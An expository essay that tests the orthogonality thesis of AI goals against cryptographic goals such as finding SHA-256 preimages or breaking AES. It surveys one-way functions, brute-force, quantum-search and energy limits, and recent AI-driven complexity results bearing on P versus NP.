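# Hash preimages and secure ciphers as goals that no level of intelligence makes easy

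## The claim that any goal can go with any level of intelligence

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary independently. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal axes meet at right angles and a point can move along one without moving along the other. The thesis matters mostly in arguments about advanced AI, where it counters the common reassurance that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to work out what is right, and would do it.

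Some goals from cryptography raise a problem for this claim. Banks, phones and websites rely on puzzles that cryptographers believe nobody can solve in practice, such as finding an input that a given public procedure turns into a given output. An agent could want to solve one of these puzzles more than it wants anything else. If extra intelligence would not help it do so, it is unclear what it means for that goal to "go with" a high level of intelligence. How serious the problem is depends on the version of the claim, and its proponents have made more than one.

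### Bostrom's thesis and its hedge

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the claim its standard wording, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". A final goal, also called a terminal goal, is one the agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one the agent wants because it helps to get something else, as most people want money.

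Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, regardless of whether the ends are wise. An AI whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay could therefore be a superb planner. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be flawless at getting what he wants.

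Bostrom's "more or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal counts as an agent's own only if it connects to the machinery that makes the agent's decisions, and that connection may take processing power. An intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. These caveats are all about having or keeping a goal, and Bostrom has none for a goal that an agent can easily hold but cannot achieve. He writes that intelligent search for plans "can be performed in the service of any goal", and that is true even if the search never finds anything.

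Later short versions of the claim are qualified in other places. In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says intelligence can serve "any compact goal". The "Orthogonality" page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, says "(almost) any goal". Neither qualification obviously excludes the cryptographic cases, and "find an input with this hash value" is about as compact as a goal can be.

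### A planner with an exchangeable objective

Much of the thesis's appeal comes from a simple picture of an agent as two parts. An objective scores outcomes, and a planner predicts the results of different courses of action and picks one that leads to a high score. Navigation software works roughly like this. The same route-finding code can look for the quickest route or the one with the fewest tolls if the programmer changes only what it adds up. Whatever the objective $U$, the planner has the same task, which is to look for a policy $\pi$ (a plan for what to do in each situation) that makes the expected score $E[U \mid \pi]$ high.

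Stuart Armstrong's essay *General purpose intelligence* makes the same point about agents that maximize a utility function, which is a numerical objective. A designer can demonstrate the thesis by swapping one function for another without changing the planner. The extreme case is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that accepts any utility function. No computer can run AIXI, and its computable variants need impractical amounts of computing power. Armstrong also concedes that neural networks and human beings have no separate component for the objective, so he needs other arguments for them.

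In one of those arguments, a person with a gun to their head will put great effort into almost any task the gunman names, and the threat does not change their intelligence. Armstrong proposes building both parties into a single machine, in which a simple component measures progress towards some goal and threatens a capable component whose goal is to survive. The two components could also act as employer and employee, with pay in place of the threat. The measuring component can be simple because it only has to detect whether the goal is being met.

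Armstrong excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complex that they cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or one that takes five years to check. Neither exclusion applies to a cryptographic puzzle. It fits on one line, and a laptop can check a proposed answer in a fraction of a second.

### Yudkowsky's weak and strong forms

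Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis* is the version of the thesis that deals openly with hard goals. He wrote it for Arbital, an explanatory website, and the AI Alignment Forum now hosts a copy. Its weak form is that for any tractable goal, there is a possible agent that optimizes it. A goal's tractability depends on how much computation it takes to find actions that achieve it. Making paperclips is tractable, so a paperclip-making agent is possible.

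The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unaware of some fact about itself, and that "the agent is as tractable as the goal". On this view, any difficulty lies in working out which policies would lead to high scores, and being an agent with that goal adds no further difficulty. Other writers use "strong" differently. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, for instance, disputes the idea that arbitrary goals would survive training, competition and self-improvement, but grants that strange minds are possible.

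Yudkowsky's claim is about which agents could exist. One of the revisions that Morpheus, Yudkowsky and Bensinger made to *Orthogonality Thesis* changed the wording from no extra difficulty in "creating" such an agent to no extra difficulty in its "existence". The claim doesn't cover whether anyone on Earth could or would build the agent. It also doesn't require every design to accept every goal. For example, one computable relative of AIXI can only care about its own sensory input, but Yudkowsky considers that a fact about the design that has no bearing on the thesis.

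To make the strong form concrete he offers a thought experiment about payment. Aliens arrive and credibly promise a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip we make. We would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. We would build factories, and we would still remember to grow food, because starving people make no paperclips. The strong form then says that an agent that wants paperclips for themselves can be at least as good at making them as we would be when paid, or as a superintelligent version of us would be. If $V_{\text{paid}}(U)$ is how well an agent can do at objective $U$ for a fee, and $V_{\text{own}}(U)$ is how well an equally well-resourced agent can do when $U$ is all it wants, the claim is

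$$V_{\text{own}}(U) \ge V_{\text{paid}}(U).$$

Strong orthogonality would be false if, for example, any agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake needed a mental blind spot to keep it from noticing how pointless they are, and the blind spot made it worse at planning. A superintelligence paid to make paperclips would not have this defect and would outperform it. To avoid making the thesis true by definition, Yudkowsky counts only the search for outward actions that achieve a goal as part of its difficulty. If an agent found it unusually hard to keep wanting paperclips, or to design a successor that wants them, this would be evidence against the thesis rather than part of the goal's difficulty.

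How exact the match has to be is less settled. In the comments on Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky suggested that a paperclip maximizer about 95% as cognitively efficient as any rival with equal resources would be enough. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the gap disappears as agents become more sophisticated, and thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence was far too high under either standard. A 5% gap could matter for making paperclips, but would hardly matter for a goal that no agent can achieve.

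Whether an agent wants a thing for itself or for a fee makes little difference to the work of getting it. Arbital's *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals* explains this with a chain of subgoals. An agent that wants to make paperclips across the galaxy needs matter. To get matter it needs probes, to build probes it needs titanium in one place, and to move the titanium it has to lay rails for a cart. An agent that wants only to hoard matter lays the same rails and spends nearly all its thinking on the same engineering problems. The final goal changes very little of the work further down the chain. This seems right for most goals, and it applies to puzzles too, since the puzzle is the same whether someone wants the solution for its own sake or for the prize money.

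The inequality compares two agents with each other. It sets no minimum for either of them, and this is where cryptography comes in.

### Hashes, preimages and ciphers

A hash function is a fast public procedure that turns any input, from a single word to a feature film, into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, which is widely used, produces 256 bits (zeros and ones), and SHA-512 produces 512. The same input always gives the same output, which Devadas (2026) calls "random-looking" in *One-Way Hash Functions*, a set of MIT lecture notes. Changing one letter of the input produces an output that appears unrelated to the old one.

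A preimage of a hash value is an input that produces it. Going forwards, from input to hash value, takes a tiny fraction of a second. Going backwards is supposed to be hopeless. NIST's *Preimage resistance*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, asks that for a randomly chosen hash value it be "computationally infeasible" to find any preimage. (A one-way function is, roughly, any function that is easy to compute and hard to invert in this way.)

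A toy hash function takes a whole number from 0 to 15 (four bits), squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by 19, then keeps the remainder of that after dividing by 8. The output is a number from 0 to 7 (three bits). For the input 8, the square is 64, the first remainder is 7, and the second is also 7, so 8 is a preimage of 7. Going backwards means starting with the output 7 and finding an input that produces it.

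Suppose now that someone has only the output, 7, and wants an input that gives it. The plainest method is brute force, which means trying candidates one after another until one works. The inputs from 0 upwards give these outputs:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0 |

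The ninth try succeeds. Carrying on turns up a second preimage, 11, and shows that no input at all gives 2.

The toy function also has a weakness. From input 4 onwards, its outputs read the same in both directions, because any two inputs that add up to 19 have squares with the same remainder. Anyone who notices this can skip half of those inputs. Intelligence helps when a function has a pattern to exploit. The designers of SHA-256 tried to leave no useful pattern, and if they succeeded, an intelligent searcher can do little better than a stupid one who tries one input after another. SHA-256 has $2^{256}$ possible outputs, a number with 78 digits.

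An agent might have the goal of reading one particular encrypted message without the key, much as it might have the goal of finding one particular preimage. A cipher uses a key to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable one, the ciphertext, and anyone with the key can turn it back. One of the oldest ciphers shifts every letter along the alphabet by a fixed number of places, and that number is the key. It can be broken by brute force, trying each of the 25 shifts until words appear, which takes a few minutes with a pencil. Modern ciphers have far too many keys for that, and their designers aim to ensure that no quicker method works.

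### Two goals that no payment would help with

Yudkowsky includes an extreme example of such a goal in his statement of the thesis. His example is an agent that wants the SHA-512 hash of a digitized description of the universe's quantum state to be zero as often as possible. He calls this "an exceptionally intractable kind of goal" and adds that if aliens offered to pay us for it, we still could not figure out how to do it.

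That example combines several difficulties, and only one of them comes from the hash. The agent cannot read the state of the whole universe, and it is itself part of what is hashed. Anything it does changes the input and affects the output in a way it cannot foresee. If SHA-512 behaves as its designers hoped, the value comes out as zero about once in $2^{512}$ tries, whatever the agent does. The agent could not check its progress either, so the goal would also fail Armstrong's filter.

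A simpler goal, printing any string whose SHA-256 hash is all zeros, isolates the cryptography. The agent may choose the string freely and anyone can verify success immediately, so the only difficulty is working backwards from the hash to a string that produces it.

The other goal on Yudkowsky's list is to make the number of apples on a table both even and odd. Payment fails here for a different reason: no arrangement of apples counts as success, so even unlimited computing power would not help. A preimage almost certainly exists, but nobody knows a practical way to find one. There are $2^{512}$ strings of 512 bits and only $2^{256}$ possible SHA-256 values, so each value has, on average, $2^{256}$ preimages among strings of that length alone.

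Yudkowsky uses both examples to show where the thesis no longer implies that an agent can succeed. A sceptical commenter on the Arbital page was uneasy about such limits, arguing that if the thesis covers only "whatever goals powerful cognitive agents can have", it is a tautology, and the interesting work is finding out which goals those are. The commenter also noted that tractable search seems to concern how hard goals are to accomplish, when the thesis was supposed to be about how hard they are to hold. Both complaints apply to finding a hash preimage. It is a short, consistent, easily checked goal that "any goal" ought to include, but as far as anyone knows, even the most intelligent agent possible would fail at it. This leaves open whether it is a counterexample to the thesis or a case that the clause about tractability already allows for.

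## What a one-way function is and what brute force costs

How much of a problem hash preimages pose for the orthogonality thesis depends on how hard they are to find. Cryptographers make claims of very different strengths about this. The basic one is that certain functions are one-way, meaning easy to compute and hard to invert. This doesn't rule out attacks faster than brute force, though people often think it does. In 2011, three cryptographers found such an attack on AES, the standard cipher behind most internet traffic, but it was only about four times faster.

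### The definition

Let $f$ be a function from strings of bits to strings of bits. It is one-way if some polynomial-time algorithm computes $f(x)$ from $x$, and if for every probabilistic polynomial-time algorithm $A$ the probability

$$\Pr_{x \leftarrow \{0,1\}^n}\left[\, f\big(A(1^n, f(x))\big) = f(x) \,\right]$$

is negligible as a function of $n$.

The formula describes a game. A referee picks a string $x$ of $n$ bits at random, computes $f(x)$ and gives the result to $A$, the inverter. The inverter wins if it returns any string that $f$ maps to the same output, even if it is not $x$. It also receives $1^n$, a row of $n$ ones, because its time limit depends on the length of what it reads. Without this padding, a function that outputs only the length of its input would count as one-way, since the inverter would not have time to write out a string of that length.

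An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. Doubling $n$ multiplies $n^3$ by eight, but it squares $2^n$. "Probabilistic" means that the inverter may make random choices. Srinivasan and Fu (2023), in the Toronto course notes *Lecture 2*, define a negligible probability as one that eventually falls below $1/p(n)$ for every polynomial $p$. So $2^{-n}$ is negligible and $1/n^{10}$ is not. An inverter with a success rate of $1/n^{10}$ would solve, on average, one puzzle in every $n^{10}$, which is still a polynomial amount of work. With a negligible success rate, no polynomial number of attempts gives it a decent chance of solving even one.

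The word "every" connects the definition to the orthogonality thesis, because it covers algorithms that nobody has thought of yet. If an agent runs as a polynomial-time computation, it is one of the $A$s, whatever its intelligence consists of. Srinivasan and Fu's notes also describe inverters that use a different machine for each input length, with no limit on the time spent designing each one. Even a million years of planning would not help against a function that is one-way in this sense, as long as the machine that does the inverting has to be small and fast. Nobody has proved that any such function exists.

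### Random puzzles and worst cases

The referee picks an input at random and gives the inverter the resulting output. In the toy hash function from the previous section, four of the sixteen inputs give 1 and none gives 2, so the inverter would receive 1 a quarter of the time and never receive 2. Discarding information is not enough to make a function one-way. A function that outputs zeros for every input discards all the information in it, but is easy to invert because any string is a correct preimage.

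Worst-case hardness is a much weaker property, since it requires only that every fast algorithm fails on some inputs. Hirsch (2024), in *Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, states a theorem that functions with this property exist if P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some puzzles whose answers can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Worst-case hardness is not enough for cryptography, because the hard inputs could be so rare that nobody ever encounters one.

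Multiplication illustrates the difference. Suppose two random whole numbers are multiplied, and the task is to find any two whole numbers above 1 with the same product. Some products are very hard to factor, but in three out of four cases at least one of the original numbers is even, so 2 is a factor and the task is trivial. If the original numbers are large random primes instead, almost all of the easy cases disappear, and multiplication becomes a serious candidate for a one-way function.

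A few functions are as hard to invert on average as in the worst case. One is modular exponentiation, which Trevisan (2009), in *Notes for Lecture 11*, gives as a candidate one-way function. It takes $x$ to $g^x \bmod p$, the remainder when $g^x$ is divided by a prime $p$, where the powers of $g$ run through all the numbers from 1 to $p-1$. Recovering $x$ is the discrete logarithm problem. Suppose an algorithm solves one random instance in a hundred. Someone who wants to solve a particular instance $y = g^x$ can pick a random $r$ and multiply $y$ by $g^r$ to get $g^{x+r}$, which is a random instance. If the algorithm solves it, they subtract $r$ from the answer to get $x$. If it fails, they try another $r$, and they need about a hundred attempts on average. So if any instance is hard for a given $p$ and $g$, nearly all of them are, but nobody has a comparable argument for SHA-256.

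Average-case hardness matters more than worst-case hardness for the orthogonality thesis, because an agent that wants to read an encrypted message or invert a hash usually faces a randomly generated puzzle. If the function were hard only in the worst case, a sufficiently clever agent might solve nearly every puzzle it came across.

### Growing families and fixed functions

The definition concerns how hard inversion becomes as $n$ grows without limit. SHA-256 always produces 256 bits, so strictly speaking the definition doesn't apply to it. Even $2^{256}$ steps is a constant, which counts as polynomial. A function can also be one-way and still be easy to invert at every length anyone would use, because the definition requires inversion to be hard only once $n$ is large enough and sets no limit on how large that is.

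Trevisan therefore also gives a concrete version. A function is $(t, \varepsilon)$-one-way if every algorithm of complexity at most $t$ (roughly, its running time plus the size of its program) inverts it on a random input with probability at most $\varepsilon$. This definition can apply to a single function, so one could conjecture, for instance, that no algorithm of complexity at most $2^{100}$ finds a preimage of a random string's SHA-256 value with probability above $2^{-50}$.

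A celebrated theorem shows how to build extremely secure encryption from any function that is one-way in the growing-$n$ sense, but Trevisan warns that a system built by following the proof would probably need gigabyte-long keys and days of processing for each encryption. The claim that SHA-256 is one-way is a concrete conjecture about one procedure, so a theorem about families of functions would not settle it.

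### Preimages, second preimages and collisions

Cryptographers want a hash function to resist more than one kind of attack. In the previous section, the agent had an output and wanted a preimage, which is an input that produces that output. In a second-preimage attack, the agent has an input and wants a different one with the same output. In the toy function, 8 and 11 both give 7, so an agent that has 8 would look for 11. A collision is any two different inputs with the same output, and an attacker looking for one can choose both inputs.

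Collisions are much easier to find than preimages. In the toy function, trying inputs from 0 upwards gives the outputs 0, 1, 4, 1, so a collision appears on the fourth try, whereas finding a preimage of 7 took nine tries. This is because $q$ hash values form about $q^2/2$ pairs, so if each pair matches with probability $2^{-n}$, a match becomes likely once $q$ is around $2^{n/2}$. For a well-designed hash with 256-bit outputs, brute force therefore needs about $2^{128}$ evaluations to find a collision, and about $2^{256}$ to find a preimage or a second preimage.

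Collision resistance is also a stronger property in theory than one-wayness. *Cryptographic Hashing From Strong One-Way Functions* (Holmgren and Lombardi, 2018) describes building collision-resistant functions from arbitrary one-way functions as a long-standing open problem. No construction that uses the one-way function only as a black box is known to be able to succeed, and this is a proven limit that holds even if no fast algorithm can invert the function much better than by guessing. Finding a preimage is a harder goal than finding a collision, so a collision attack, like most of the famous attacks on older hash functions, can leave preimages as hard to find as before.

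### What beats brute force

One-wayness rules out only efficient inversion, so a one-way function may still be invertible much faster than by brute force. Suppose the fastest way to invert some function on $n$-bit inputs took $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ steps. For $n = 10{,}000$, that is $2^{100}$ steps, while brute force would take up to $2^{10{,}000}$. The function could still be one-way, because $2^{\sqrt{n}}$ grows faster than every polynomial.

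Factoring is a real case of this kind. RSA, a widely used public-key system, relies on a public number $N$ that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. Take $N = 6{,}895{,}601$. Trying the divisors 2, 3, 4 and so on finds the factor 1,931 on the 1,930th try. An old method of Fermat's looks for a square that exceeds $N$ by another square. The first whole number whose square exceeds $N$ is 2,626, and 125 numbers later it turns out that $2{,}751^2 - N = 820^2$. Then

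$$N = (2{,}751 - 820)(2{,}751 + 820) = 1{,}931 \times 3{,}571.$$

That is 126 tries in place of 1,930. The number field sieve, the best general method known for large numbers, also factors $N$ by finding a pair of squares, though it gets them in a far more elaborate way. Its running time is roughly

$$\exp\!\left(1.92\,(\ln N)^{1/3}(\ln\ln N)^{2/3}\right),$$

which for a 2,048-bit RSA number comes to about $2^{117}$ steps. Trying every divisor could take $2^{1{,}024}$. The best methods for discrete logarithms are similarly far ahead of brute force, as Trevisan notes. Mathematical ingenuity has made an enormous difference to both problems, and yet $2^{117}$ steps is still far more than anyone can carry out.

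For AES, the gain over brute force is tiny. AES encrypts data in 128-bit blocks with a key of 128, 192 or 256 bits. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) presented the first attacks on the full cipher that recover the key faster than brute force. The attacks need about $2^{126.1}$, $2^{189.7}$ and $2^{254.4}$ computations for the three key lengths.

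The attack still covers every key but does less work on each. It sorts the keys into square grids with $2^d$ rows and $2^d$ columns. For the last few rounds of the cipher, the attacker builds a biclique, a structure that links $2^d$ intermediate states to $2^d$ ciphertexts so that each pairing belongs to one key in the grid. Building it takes about $2 \cdot 2^d$ computations, although it covers $2^{2d}$ keys. For the remaining rounds, the attacker stores one computation for each row and one for each column, then recalculates only the parts that differ from key to key. Bogdanov and colleagues put the advantage over brute force at a factor of 3 to 5. The attack on 128-bit keys also needs the key's owner to decrypt $2^{88}$ chosen blocks, or about $3 \times 10^{26}$, so it is not a practical threat.

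Huang and Lai (2014), in *What is the effective key length for a block cipher*, describe an attack on every practical block cipher that takes $2^k(1-\varepsilon)$ steps for a $k$-bit key, with $\varepsilon > 0$. Adding rounds to the cipher makes $\varepsilon$ smaller but never zero. If brute force means running the whole cipher afresh for each key, it is never quite the best attack on a practical cipher. Cryptographers can reasonably hope that no attack beats it by much.

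### Quantum search

Grover's algorithm, a search method for quantum computers, beats brute force on any puzzle with checkable answers. A quantum computer can hold all $N$ candidates in superposition, a state in which each candidate has an amplitude, and the chance of reading out a candidate is the square of its amplitude. Reading out straight away would be no better than a random guess. Each Grover step flips the sign of the amplitudes of the correct candidates and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which makes the correct ones larger. If $K$ of the $N$ candidates are correct, the chance of reading out a correct one after $j$ steps is

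$$\sin^2\big((2j+1)\theta\big), \quad \text{where } \sin\theta = \sqrt{K/N}.$$

In the toy function, two of the sixteen inputs give 7, so two Grover steps would find one of them with about 95% probability. When only one of $2^n$ candidates is correct, the probability of finding it peaks after about $\frac{\pi}{4} 2^{n/2}$ steps.

For SHA-256 this means about $2^{128}$ steps, each of which takes a lot of computation. In *Estimating the cost of generic quantum pre-image attacks...*, Amy, Di Matteo and colleagues (2016) designed a circuit for the attack and estimated what it would take to run on a quantum computer with error correction. The attack would need about 6,200 error-corrected qubits and $2^{153.8}$ cycles. At ten million cycles a second, a speed they consider achievable, it would take about $6 \times 10^{31}$ years.

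Adding machines speeds up a quantum search less than an ordinary one. A hundred ordinary computers finish a brute-force search in a hundredth of the time one would take. A hundred quantum computers can also split the candidates evenly, but searching a hundredth of the candidates still takes a tenth of the steps, so they finish only ten times faster than one. Karagiannis (2026) calculated the effect of this limit in *Machine-Checked Depth-Constrained Costs for Grover Attacks on AES and SHA-2*, with computer-checked proofs for the arithmetic. If each machine may run for at most $2^{96}$ cycles (about 250 trillion years at the same speed), finding a SHA-256 preimage takes around $6 \times 10^{34}$ quantum computers.

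RSA is much more vulnerable to quantum computers, because a different method, Shor's algorithm, factors numbers in polynomial time. Multiplying primes can therefore be one-way only against ordinary computers.

| Goal | Candidates to try | Best known method, ordinary computer | Best known method, quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor a 2,048-bit RSA number | $2^{1{,}024}$ | about $2^{117}$ steps | polynomial time |
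| Find an AES-128 key | $2^{128}$ | about $2^{126.1}$ | about $2^{64}$ Grover steps |
| Find a SHA-256 preimage | about $2^{256}$ | about $2^{256}$ | about $2^{128}$ Grover steps |

### The conjecture that brute force is best

The last row of the table reflects a separate, stronger conjecture that an ordinary computer can do essentially no better than brute force against a good hash function. Specialists sometimes conflate this with one-wayness. Amy and colleagues, for example, describe a one-way function as one whose inputs an attacker must systematically search. That definition would exclude the multiplication of large primes, which can be reversed faster than by exhaustive search.

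Cryptographers usually express the stronger conjecture by treating the hash as a random function, or "random oracle". They imagine that the first time anyone submits an input, the function picks the output by tossing 256 fair coins, and that it gives the same answer whenever that input comes up again. After $q$ different inputs, the chance of having hit a particular $n$-bit output is

$$1 - (1 - 2^{-n})^q \approx q/2^n$$

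as long as $q$ is much smaller than $2^n$. Nothing about the outputs so far gives any hint about which input to try next. Every searcher therefore has the same chance per try, and in this idealised setting intelligence really is useless for choosing candidates. It can still help with building faster machines or getting hold of more of them.

But SHA-256 is not a random function. It is a short, public program that mixes its input in 64 rounds. Holmgren and Lombardi call the random-function model heuristic, and point out that random functions have some properties that no real hash function can have. The narrower conjecture about preimages is that knowing the structure of SHA-256 gives no useful help in working backwards.

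"No useful help" must allow for small savings here too. Bogdanov and colleagues applied their technique to a hash function component built from AES-128, with 128-bit outputs. They could find a preimage with 63% probability in about $2^{125.8}$ computations, whereas a random function would take $2^{128}$ tries for the same probability.

The stronger conjecture can fail without making the goal any easier in practice. An attack that found SHA-256 preimages in $2^{200}$ steps would refute it, but no agent in the solar system could complete that many steps. A goal stays out of reach at every level of intelligence as long as the best possible attack is infeasible, even if that attack is much faster than brute force.

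### The energy needed to try everything

Physics seems to offer a way to determine which brute-force searches are infeasible without any conjecture about algorithms. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit of information releases at least $k_B T \ln 2$ of energy as heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant ($1.38 \times 10^{-23}$ joules per kelvin) and $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings. Ordinary computers constantly erase bits, because many of their logic gates turn two input bits into one output bit.

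Suppose, very generously, that a machine erases only one bit for each candidate it tries, and that it sheds its heat into deep space at about 3 kelvin. Each trial then costs

$$1.38 \times 10^{-23} \times 3 \times 0.693 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{-23} \text{ joules.}$$

Running $2^{256}$ trials, or about $1.16 \times 10^{77}$, would take a total of $3.3 \times 10^{54}$ joules. Riedinger (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Quantum Search*, estimates that the Sun will put out $8 \times 10^{43}$ joules over the rest of its life, about five billion years. The search would need about 40 billion times that much energy.

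For $2^{128}$ trials, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, the same calculation gives only $9.8 \times 10^{15}$ joules, which a 65-megawatt data centre uses in about five years. On Earth, at around 300 kelvin, the minimum is a hundred times higher, about $10^{18}$ joules, or what thirty large power stations produce in a year. Refrigeration doesn't help, because the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the computer saves. Humanity could supply that much energy, though it would be absurd to use it to find one key.

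Two things protect a 128-bit key from brute force: real computers use vastly more energy per trial than the minimum set by Landauer's limit, and the trials take time. A billion machines that each tested a billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try every key. Landauer's limit alone would not protect the key.

The calculation for $2^{256}$ depends on the machine erasing bits. A reversible computer, in which every step can also run backwards, need not erase anything along the way. In *Thermodynamic Analysis of Classical and Quantum Search Algorithms*, Perlner and Liu (2017) study "Brownian" computers, in which random thermal motion moves the machine back and forth through its steps. In their version for brute-force search, nothing pushes the machine forwards. It wanders among the candidates until it reaches a solution and stops, and nearly all the energy goes into setting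 up its memory. The energy needed to search $N$ candidates then scales as $N/t$, where $t$ is the time available, so a longer search can use less energy. Grover's algorithm scales in the same way in their model.

With Planck's constant $\hbar$ to fix the units, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, a $2^{256}$ search lasting five billion years would need only

$$\frac{\hbar N}{t} \approx \frac{1.05 \times 10^{-34} \times 1.16 \times 10^{77}}{1.6 \times 10^{17}} \approx 8 \times 10^{25} \text{ joules.}$$

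The Sun gives off that much energy in about a fifth of a second, but the search is still hopeless because it needs too many machines. By Perlner and Liu's estimate of how fast thermal motion can drive a computation, each machine at 3 kelvin could take at most about $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ steps a second. Even if a trial took only one step, the search would need about $3 \times 10^{48}$ machines, and the Earth contains only about $10^{50}$ atoms.

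Quantum computers weaken the energy argument further. Riedinger derives a minimum for an ideal quantum search that finds an $n$-bit key with probability $P_s$ in time $t$:

$$W \ge \sqrt{2^n P_s - 1}\;\frac{\hbar}{t}.$$

By this formula, a 65-megawatt quantum data centre could in principle find a 256-bit key in less than a tenth of a second. Nobody knows how to build anything like it. The formula assumes a perfectly isolated machine that loses no energy to friction, and it takes as given a component that tests for the right key. Perlner and Liu cite an argument that such frictionless machines are unrealistic because they cannot correct their own errors. The estimates from Karagiannis and from Amy and colleagues are a much better guide to the resources quantum search would need on the kind of hardware engineers hope to build. Even so, the usual energy argument leaves open the possibility that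 some machine could complete a 256-bit search.

Riedinger imagines converting all the matter within the cosmic horizon, the region whose contents could ever reach us, into energy for a single ideal quantum computer. Even if it ran until the stars stop forming, some 100 trillion years from now, it would not be guaranteed to find a key longer than about 830 bits. That limit applies to any agent that has to search for the key, however intelligent, but not to one that finds a shortcut through the cipher's structure.

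## Whether functions that are hard to invert exist

Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. So nobody has ruled out a fast way to invert SHA-256, or any other function that is easy to compute. A proof would also settle whether P equals NP, the best-known open question in computer science.

### How inversion relates to P versus NP

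P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions some algorithm can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. A computer can instantly check a proposed group by looking up its 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group much faster than trying every set of 300 users. The general version of this problem is one of tens of thousands that are "NP-complete", meaning that a fast algorithm for any of them would give fast algorithms for every problem in NP.

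Finding a preimage is also a search with an easy check, since anyone can run the function forwards on a proposed answer. Andrews (2011), in *Impagliazzo’s Five Worlds*, uses this to show that if P = NP, every function that is easy to compute is also easy to invert. Suppose a fast algorithm answers any yes-or-no question in NP, and someone wants an input for which the toy hash function from earlier gives 7. They first ask whether any such input starts with 0 when written as four bits. None does, so the first bit must be 1. They then ask about inputs starting with 10, 100 and 1000, get a yes each time, and end up with 1000, which is 8. This takes four questions, one for each bit, so finding a SHA-256 preimage among the strings of 512 bits would take 512.

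So if one-way functions exist, P ≠ NP. Nobody knows whether the converse holds, since P ≠ NP guarantees only worst-case hardness.

### P versus NP at the end of 2026

P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to both Fortnow and *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's column on mathematics and AI. In the weeks before, AI systems had settled two related questions, and the answers had opposite implications for how hard computation is.

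In October, OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This conjecture from 1999 concerns 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem in which the task is to find true-or-false values for $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions, such as "$x$ is true, or $y$ is false, or $z$ is true". The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some fixed $c > 0$. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes about

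$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, and the exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$. Anthropic's version came from an internal Claude model, which found the core algorithm with no human input, as Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) recounts.

Researchers had trusted the hypothesis enough to derive many other hardness results from it, so its failure is a warning about hardness conjectures in general. But OpenAI's algorithm does not help find preimages. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131{,}071}$ variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Fortnow adds that it gives nothing new for some other NP problems, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Translating a SHA-256 preimage search has the same drawback, since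 the formula needs many thousands of variables for the computation's intermediate bits.

In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows $a, b$ and $c, d$, the determinant is $ad - bc$ and the permanent is $ad + bc$. For larger tables too, the permanent is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. Computers calculate determinants quickly, but Anthropic proved that any method of calculating the permanent of an $n \times n$ table by additions and multiplications needs at least $2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$ operations, for some $c > 0$. This bound eventually exceeds every polynomial in $n$.

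This is the kind of lower bound cryptographers want, but for a restricted type of computation. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that circuits that only add and multiply could be much weaker than ordinary ones. For instance, you can easily tell whether such a circuit computes anything other than zero by trying random numbers, but the matching question for circuits made of logic gates is NP-complete, even for very shallow ones.

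The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the October result and raised it to 96% after the November one.

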